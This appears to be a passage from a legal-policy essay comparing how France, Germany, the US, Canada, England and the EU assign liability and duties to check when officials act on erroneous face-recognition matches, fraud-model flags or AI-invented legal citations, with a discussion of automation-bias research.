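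French administrative courts have held since 1973 that an unlawful decision is in itself a fault, even if the official merely misjudged the situation. If a model wrongly stopped a woman's benefit, she would have to prove that the decision was unlawful and that it cost her money, but nobody's state of mind would matter.

In Germany, the state generally pays only if an official intentionally or negligently breached a duty owed to the claimant. The claimant does not have to name the official. Judges measure negligence against what a conscientious official would have done, and an official is usually not negligent if a panel of professional judges considered her action lawful.

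A German statute of 1981 would have made the state liable in many cases without fault. Under one clause, if an authority used a technical device instead of people to exercise public power, a failure of the device would have counted as a breach of duty whenever the same failure by a person would have. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the statute down in 1982 because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The clause would have fit a fully automatic benefit refusal well, but not Marcus's arrest, which people decided on.

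Germany has its own no-fault statute for arrests. It compensates people for detention if the court acquits them or the authorities drop the case, unless they brought the detention on themselves. It covers financial loss and adds a flat sum for each day, which parliament raised to €75 in 2020. Marcus would receive €2,250 for his 30 days in detention and €3,000 for his lost wages.

Marcus would have the most difficulty in the United States. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a challenge to a New York rule that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave, the Supreme Court held that people can sue a city under section 1983 for its own policies or customs. But a city, unlike an ordinary employer, is not liable just because an employee broke the law at work.

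If the city had a written rule telling officers to arrest anyone the software ranked first, Marcus could sue the city over that rule. The city could not claim qualified immunity, even if its leaders thought the rule was lawful, because the Supreme Court refused in 1980 to extend that defence to cities. If he sued over poor training instead, he would have to prove that the city was deliberately indifferent. Either way, he would have to show that his arrest violated the Constitution, which a valid warrant and an honest affidavit normally rule out. Some states, including New York, make cities pay for their officers' wrongs under state law, but probable cause defeats those claims too.

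The rules would be different if federal agents had arrested him. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' "negligent or wrongful" acts. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a couple in North Carolina said that sonic booms from military planes had damaged their house. The Supreme Court held that the Act does not allow strict liability, even for activities as dangerous as blasting. The Act also excludes many decisions that involve an official's discretion. In 2017 FBI agents broke into the wrong house near Atlanta, and the lead agent blamed his satellite navigation device. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent the family's case back to a lower court, partly to reconsider whether that exception applied.

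The table shows how Marcus would fare in each country if local police arrested him.

| | 30 days in jail, everyone careful | Released the same day, everyone careful | 30 days in jail, detective careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Full compensation | Probably nothing | Full compensation |
| Germany | €2,250 plus €3,000 in wages | €75 plus the day's wages | Possibly more for his distress |
| United States | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing under section 1983, because carelessness is not recklessness |

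The national labels are therefore a poor guide to how a claimant will fare. After a single day in custody, Marcus would do better in Germany, where state liability is supposed to depend on fault, than in France.

### Who should bear the cost of a careful mistake?

The best argument for holding the state strictly liable is that people would actually get compensation. The Robodebt claimants won the larger of their two settlements only after a royal commission had uncovered documents about what senior officials knew. Under strict liability, Marcus could claim by submitting a form with the dates of his detention and his payslips.

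Strict liability can also change what an agency does. The fraud model flagged 160 false claims and 980 honest ones. If stopping a false claim saves €5,000 and stopping an honest one causes €1,500 of damage, for example in rent arrears and bank charges, then stopping every flagged claim saves the agency €800,000 but costs honest people €1.47 million.

If only one honest claimant in 20 can prove that somebody was careless, the agency pays €73,500 in compensation and the model looks like good value. Properly checking each flag, at €100 a time, would cost €114,000, more than it could save in compensation. If the agency had to compensate every honest claimant, the model would lose €670,000 without the checks. If the checks cleared nine out of ten honest claimants before their payments stopped, the agency would pay €147,000 in compensation and come out €539,000 ahead, even after paying for the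 checks.

This assumes that agencies respond to costs as companies do. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues that governments respond to votes more than to money. If the compensation comes out of general taxation, the manager who chose the model may never notice it. She would notice if it came out of her own unit's budget, but that might also leave less money for the checks.

Strict liability could make police forces too reluctant to arrest people. A force that had to pay for each innocent person it arrested, but nothing for each burglar it left free, would have a financial reason to make fewer arrests. Compensation might also be expensive, because American police make millions of arrests a year and many of the people they arrest are never convicted. Some of those people are guilty, and a no-fault scheme that depends on how the case ended would pay them too. The French and German schemes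 show that a country can afford to compensate people for pre-trial detention, but the United States detains far more people.

The strongest objection to strict criminal liability is that it punishes blameless people. That objection has much less force against a rule that only makes the state pay, and Abbott and Sarch find strict civil liability "less troubling". In 2000 the House of Lords upheld an award of £5,000 to Michelle Evans for the 59 days that an English prison governor had held her past her correct release date, although nobody thought he had done anything wrong. He had calculated the date by a method that the courts had approved at the time.

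*Just Strict Liability* goes further and argues that even a reasonable person can commit a wrong by handing a task that calls for human care to a tool that cannot care, such as dynamite or AI. This argument applies well to the caseworker's flag, because the claimant was entitled to have somebody consider his case. It applies less well to Marcus, because a detective, a witness and a judge all considered his case, although they were all mistaken.

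Abbott and Sarch also suggest a fund for harm that is nobody's fault, paid for by a tax on AI and similar to the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. The fund could cover financial losses that the EU's product rules leave out. For government tools, though, the public would pay much of the tax through the price of the software.

One drawback of automatic payment is that nobody has to find out what happened. A claimant who must prove knowledge has a reason to demand emails and logs, and sometimes finds that an official lied. If Marcus's detective had hidden the face search from the judge, the French and German detention schemes would have paid Marcus without anyone having to discover it.

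## New duties to check, and new offences for officials

Strict liability compensates people without any inquiry into what the official did. Lawmakers could instead specify what she must do with a model's output before acting on it, and make her or her agency liable if she fails, whatever she was thinking.

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the general case for this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They note that many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. An AI program has no intentions in the human sense, so someone who hands a task to one might escape those rules. Where the law would hold a human liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, Ayres and Balkin would therefore require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

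They also explain why liability sometimes requires more than carelessness. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Otherwise, people might stop discussing public affairs for fear of being sued over an honest mistake, a concern that doesn't apply to a program because it has no such liberty to protect.

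That reasoning does not cover the detective who acts on the program's output. Fear of liability might well deter her from making arrests, and American judges give this as a reason for qualified immunity. But she is using the state's power rather than her own freedom, so her claim to protection is weaker than a speaker's. Her claim is strongest when she could go to prison, so an objective standard is easier to defend in claims for compensation than in criminal cases.

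Ayres and Balkin also say that people should not get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. This principle can conflict with their rule of reasonable care. Suppose a detective relies on a colleague who compared two photographs by eye. If she leaves the comparison's weaknesses out of her affidavit, the arrested man must prove that she was at least reckless. If software made the comparison, the principle would leave her duty unchanged, but the rule of reasonable care would make it stricter. The stricter duty makes some sense, because she can ask a colleague how sure he is and why. But in the Minnesota case of Kylese Perryman, the software found no match and a human analyst made the mistake. A duty to check any lead based on resemblance would cover mistakes by both software and people.

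Gervais and Nay argue that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and they list factors for deciding when. They point to experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. Their approach might help a claimant whose case depends on intent, but the court would still have to decide which official is responsible for the system's conduct.

### When officials owe anyone a duty of care

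A person can sue for negligence only if the defendant owed him a duty of care, and officials often owe none.

Canadian law gives suspects unusually strong protection against careless investigation. Jason Hill spent more than 20 months in jail for a robbery he did not commit. Police had put his photograph in a line-up with 11 others, and he was the only Indigenous man among them. In his case, the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2007 that police owe suspects a duty to investigate as a reasonable officer would. In Canada, someone in the position of Porcha Woodruff, the pregnant woman whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, could argue that a reasonable detective would have gone to see her before arresting her. She would not have to prove recklessness.

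Hill still lost because the court judged the officers by the practice of 1995, when there were no uniform rules for line-ups. Similarly, if most forces treat a line-up as enough to confirm a face search, a court may find that reasonable. Written rules can change this by giving the court a better standard than common practice.

English courts generally hold that police owe suspects no duty of care in how they investigate. In 1994 the Court of Appeal also held that prosecutors owed no such duty to two men who had spent 22 and 85 days in custody before the cases against them collapsed. In 2007 it held that the child support agency owed none to parents who said it had mishandled their cases, partly because the statute provided its own remedies. But in 2018 the Supreme Court held that officers who carelessly injure a bystander during an arrest can be liable.

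A wrongly arrested person in England can still sue for false imprisonment, and the police must then show that the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion. An official code already imposes a duty to check, because it requires investigators to follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. Breaching that duty does not by itself make an officer liable.

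In the United States, carelessness is not enough for a claim that an official deprived someone of due process. The Supreme Court held this in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), in which a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the jail stairs. Most state courts that have considered a tort of negligent investigation have rejected it.

If a benefits agency did owe claimants a duty of care, it could easily have breached it. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. About 86% of the people the fraud model flags are honest. If each wrong stop does €1,500 of damage, and a €100 check catches nine mistakes in ten, each check prevents about €1,160 of damage on average. By Hand's test, the agency would be careless to skip it. Carol, who stops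 the payments, might not be careless, because nobody told her the error rate or gave her the time or information to check.

### What judges expect of lawyers

Courts already enforce lawyers' duty to check AI output. Lawyers have filed many arguments citing cases that a chatbot invented, and the rulings show how judges respond to different degrees of fault.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a junior barrister challenging a London council's treatment of a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or put in the false cases deliberately. In a case heard alongside it, a solicitor whose client was claiming tens of millions of pounds from a bank filed 45 citations, 18 of them invented. The client had done the research with AI tools. The solicitor had not checked it and did not know that the citations were false.

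| Case | What the judges found about fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | Two lawyers signed without reading | $1,000 fine each |
| The solicitor who trusted his client (England, 2025) | A serious failure to check, but no knowledge | Referral to his regulator |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Recklessness equivalent to bad faith | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar |
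| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Bad faith, shown partly by conscious avoidance of the truth | $5,000 fine |
| *Ayinde* (England, 2025) | Enough evidence to start contempt proceedings | None started, but referral to her regulator |

Punishments do not rise neatly with fault, partly because judges became less patient between 2023 and 2025, but how a court classifies the fault still matters. American lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing, so an honest belief in the citations does not excuse a lawyer who never checked them. In England, a lawyer who honestly believes that his false citations are real is not guilty of contempt of court.

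The same rules bind government lawyers. The lawyers in *Johnson* were defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner. In 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor in his office had used AI to prepare a filing with false citations. Prosecutors have absolute immunity for such filings, so an accused person cannot recover damages. The judge's power to punish whoever signed the filing is therefore especially important.

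Citations are easy to check. A lawyer needs only a few minutes to find out whether a case exists, using a database independent of the chatbot. She must also read the case to see whether it supports her argument, but that is a familiar task. By contrast, Fiona, the caseworker who approves 200 recommendations a day, would need 48 minutes to read one file and might still not know whether the claimant had lied. A detective who checks a face match by showing the photograph to a witness isn't using an independent source.

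Ayres and Balkin would require people who publish a chatbot's answers to take reasonable steps to verify them, though they accept that this may change once errors become rare. Relaxing the duty at that point seems right for citations, but most of a fraud model's flags can be wrong even when its error rates look low.

### Rules for face searches

The rules written for police are more specific about what counts as a check. Detroit's rules resulted from the arrest of Robert Williams for stealing watches. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the city's police had no policy on face searches when they began using them. The search in Williams's case matched his expired driving licence but not his current one. A security consultant then chose him from a line-up. She had watched the video but had not been in the shop, and she knew that the lead came from face recognition.

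The city settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. Officers may not arrest anyone on a face search alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The settlement also requires training and a review of earlier cases in which police used face searches to get arrest warrants. A federal court can enforce it for four years.

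The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2025) offers the state's police departments a model policy that cites Kentucky's statute on police face recognition. Under the policy, a trained examiner compares the photographs, and a second examiner repeats the comparison before anyone shares a possible match. The officer must then find corroborating evidence, check whether the suspect was dead or in custody at the time of the crime, and keep a written record.

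Unlike the Detroit rules, the Kentucky policy lists eyewitness identification as corroboration an officer may use, and it does not require evidence gathered before the line-up. An officer could follow the policy fully, show a witness a lookalike's photograph and arrest the wrong person. The policy would have prevented an arrest on a match alone, which is what Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges, but not necessarily an arrest like Woodruff's.

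The policy also states that it does not enlarge an employee's civil liability or create "a higher duty of care" in claims by outsiders. Under the policy, a breach can lead only to discipline or criminal charges. The risk-management institute that holds the copyright had an obvious reason to include this disclaimer, since strict rules give claimants a standard to hold a department to. A court need not accept the disclaimer in every context. Even if a breach does not establish liability, a detective who has read that a match does not establish probable cause will find it hard to claim she thought it did.

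### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the duty to check among the maker of a system, the agency that uses it and the people who operate it. The strictest rules apply to systems the Act calls high-risk, which include many that police use and those that decide who gets public benefits.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police from this confirmation requirement where they consider it disproportionate.

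Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an agency using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a facial recognition search of recorded footage. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect people's rights before first using them. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong.

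Fiona's presence would not be enough for her agency to comply. She has the authority to change a recommendation, but with two minutes and 15 seconds per file she lacks the support. The impact assessment would also be useful evidence, because a director who signed one describing the risk of wrong refusals could hardly deny later that she was aware of it. Skipping the assessment would itself be a breach by the agency, and nobody would have to prove what the director knew.

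The Act itself does not give an injured person a right to compensation, and each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used in policing and benefits.

### New offences in the UK

The UK is considering criminal offences for officials, although not because of AI. The campaign for them began after police covered up their own mistakes in the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the measures also responded to the Horizon scandal, in which courts relied on evidence from faulty accounting software to convict hundreds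 of people who ran post offices.

The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the Lords to approve it within weeks, but it was still before them on 26 November. The clauses described here come from UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* as it left the Commons. The Lords have had a newer version since 21 October, so details may differ.

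The bill would abolish the common-law offence of misconduct in public office and replace it with two new offences. It would also create a third, for misleading the public.

| Offence | Mental element | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously improper acts | Uses a public office to gain a benefit or cause someone a detriment, and knows or *ought to know* that this is seriously improper | 10 years |
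| Breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury | Knows or *ought to know* of the duty, and intentionally or recklessly causes the harm or a significant risk of it | 14 years |
| Misleading the public | Intends to mislead or is reckless about it, and knows or *ought to know* that the act is seriously improper | 2 years |

The words "ought to know" bring an objective standard into serious crimes, but they apply to only part of each offence. An official who misleads the public is guilty only if they also acted dishonestly, so a minister who repeats a vendor's inflated accuracy figure in good faith commits no crime.

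The first offence could make it easier to prosecute Denise, the manager who turned down a free audit of her fraud tool. To prove wilful blindness, a prosecutor must show that she thought it highly probable that the tool was bad. Under the bill, "using" an office includes failing to use a power, and "benefit" includes protecting a reputation. If Denise refused the audit to spare her unit embarrassment, the prosecutor would have to prove that aim and that she ought to have known it was seriously improper, but not how much she suspected. If she refused only because she was short of staff, she would not be guilty of this offence.

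Carol would probably be innocent too, although she caused a detriment by stopping an honest man's payments. According to the UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2026), the offence does not cover routine decisions unless they are seriously improper. The judge must tell jurors to consider any dishonesty, conflict of interest or breach of trust, and the size of the benefit or detriment. Of these, only the size of the detriment would count against a caseworker who believed a flag.

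The offence of failing to prevent death or serious injury covers people whose jobs include protecting others, such as police and prison officers. The notes adopt the subjective test of recklessness from *R v G* and say that the offence will not cover honest mistakes. A prison officer who put a violent man in a shared cell because she trusted a low risk score could therefore defend herself as she could now. This offence carries the longest sentence but does the least to address misplaced trust in software.

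A fourth offence may matter more for obtaining evidence. Public bodies would have a duty of candour towards inquiries and inquests, and an official who breached it could be prosecuted. The chair of an inquiry would have to impose the duty personally on the head of the body. Had this been the law in Australia, a department head would have had strong reasons to hand over inconvenient legal advice about Robodebt. But the duty would not automatically cover ombudsman investigations, and it was in one of these that Australian officials gave a misleading answer. Ministers could extend the duty to other investigations by regulation.

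The old offence mostly caught junior and mid-level staff. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, found that they accounted for 92% of the convictions it could identify, and senior office holders for only 2%. Many of those cases concerned sexual offences by police and prison officers, so the figures do not show that prosecutors let ministers off for bad decisions. The bill may not change this pattern, because a jury will often find it easier to see what a junior official did than to trace a policy back to its author.

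### Failing to prevent someone else's wrong

A "failure to prevent" offence makes the organisation liable. Under the UK's version for fraud, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains that prosecutors do not have to show that anyone senior knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

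The law firm illustrates this with a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. She knows nobody has signed the contract, and assumes she can blame the software if anyone complains. Prosecutors would look at her prompts, her training and whether she checked the draft against the contract documents, and the source of the mistake would hardly matter.

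Her crime, fraud by false representation, also has a mental element that is unusually helpful to prosecutors. A person commits it if he dishonestly makes a false or misleading statement, knowing that it is "or might be" so, and intends to make a gain or cause a loss. Perjury generally requires more. An officer who has learned that drafting software invents admissions, and signs a report unread, may know that it *might* be false without knowing that it is. A false-report offence with the same wording would cover him. It would also cover nearly everyone who had received the training, so much of the limit on its scope would have to come from the requirement of dishonesty.

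A failure-to-prevent offence still depends on an individual's crime. If Carol honestly believed the flag, she committed no fraud, so her agency cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. Command responsibility in war has the same weakness. Lawmakers could avoid it by basing the offence on the result instead. For example, they could make it an offence for an agency to demand money that people do not owe, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Such procedures might include measuring the error rate, reviewing a sample by hand and giving staff time to read files. Parliament would also have to remove the Crown's immunity, as it did for corporate manslaughter.

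Such an offence would give Denise a reason to accept the audit. It would also allow for honest error, since the agency would be guilty only if its precautions were inadequate. But an agency may collect procedures on paper just to have a defence, so a jury would need evidence that the procedures worked.

### Do people check when they should?

Much of this depends on whether a person can catch a model's mistakes. In a 2015 study, David White and colleagues tested people on the face recognition system that Australia used to screen passport applications. Participants looked at lists of candidates chosen by the software and decided whether the right person was among them. They made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

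This supports the Kentucky policy's requirement for trained examiners, but a second examiner helps less if she does not work independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that an examiner wrongly accepts an innocent lookalike 30% of the time. Two examiners working independently will both accept him only 9% of the time. If the second knows that the first found a match and simply goes along with it half the time, both will accept him about 20% of the time. Under the Kentucky policy, the second examiner receives the images only when the first has reason to believe they match, so she can guess what the first concluded.

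Experiments in other fields show what people miss when they rely on a machine. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97%. In a 2023 study of mammograms, very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of images correctly when an AI system's suggestion was right, but about 45% when it was wrong. The drop was larger for beginners, from about 80% to 20%.

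Officials do not always defer like this. The Dutch studies suggested instead that people may trust a low score more readily when it confirms a stereotype. A rule that only tells staff to be sceptical would not address this selective trust. Their agency would need to check which recommendations they accept and whom those recommendations concern.

Legal responsibility may help a little. In another experiment in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability for other things did not have the same effect. But the students had the instruments in front of them and time to look, and worrying about a lawsuit would not help Fiona catch more mistakes if she still had two minutes per file.

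Checking also carries a legal risk if jurors blame people for overriding a machine. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. People judged the doctor less harshly for following advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

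A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, but 73% did when the system had found it. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms made them less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with it.

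Neither study involved police officers or caseworkers, and a juror may feel differently about an official who locks someone up. But the results suggest that officials take a bigger personal risk when they override a correct warning than when they follow a wrong one. Suppose Fiona pays a flagged claimant after careful thought, and he turns out to be a fraudster. Her manager can see at once that she overruled the model. If she refuses an honest claimant because of the flag, she has followed the system like everybody else. A duty to check should therefore protect officials who overrule the model for good reasons and write those reasons down. Juries should also hear the model's error rate.

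### The last human in the chain

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve was closed because of an indicator light, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

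In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not identify her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

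A duty to check can produce the same result in government, and *Johnson v. Dunn* shows how this might happen. The court punished three lawyers but not their firm, because the firm had a policy on AI and had acted reasonably. That may well have been fair to the firm, but any agency can write a policy requiring staff to verify every output, set a quota that makes this impossible, and discipline those caught not checking.

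One reply is that the operator is sometimes at fault. The driver in Tempe had been looking at her phone, where a television programme was playing. A detective needs no training to notice a problem when the suspect has a tattoo and the culprit does not. If the law removed all of the detective's responsibility, she would have no reason to look.

The law can also place the duty on those higher up, as the AI Act does by requiring agencies to support the people who oversee a system. The judges in *Ayinde* took a similar view. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because other people might have failed to train or supervise the junior barrister, and they said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures themselves. A court could judge an official's care by the time, information and authority she had, and judge the agency by whether it gave her enough of each.

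The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that this goes far enough. In a 2022 article he reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide it. The policies may do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and shift responsibility to frontline staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

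Fiona's agency could easily gather that evidence by putting 100 recommendations it knows are wrong into her ordinary queue and counting how many she corrects. If she corrects 20, her approval is a weak safeguard, and a director who has read the result and changes nothing is aware of the risk. If lawmakers made the test compulsory, the director could not avoid learning of the risk by declining to run it.
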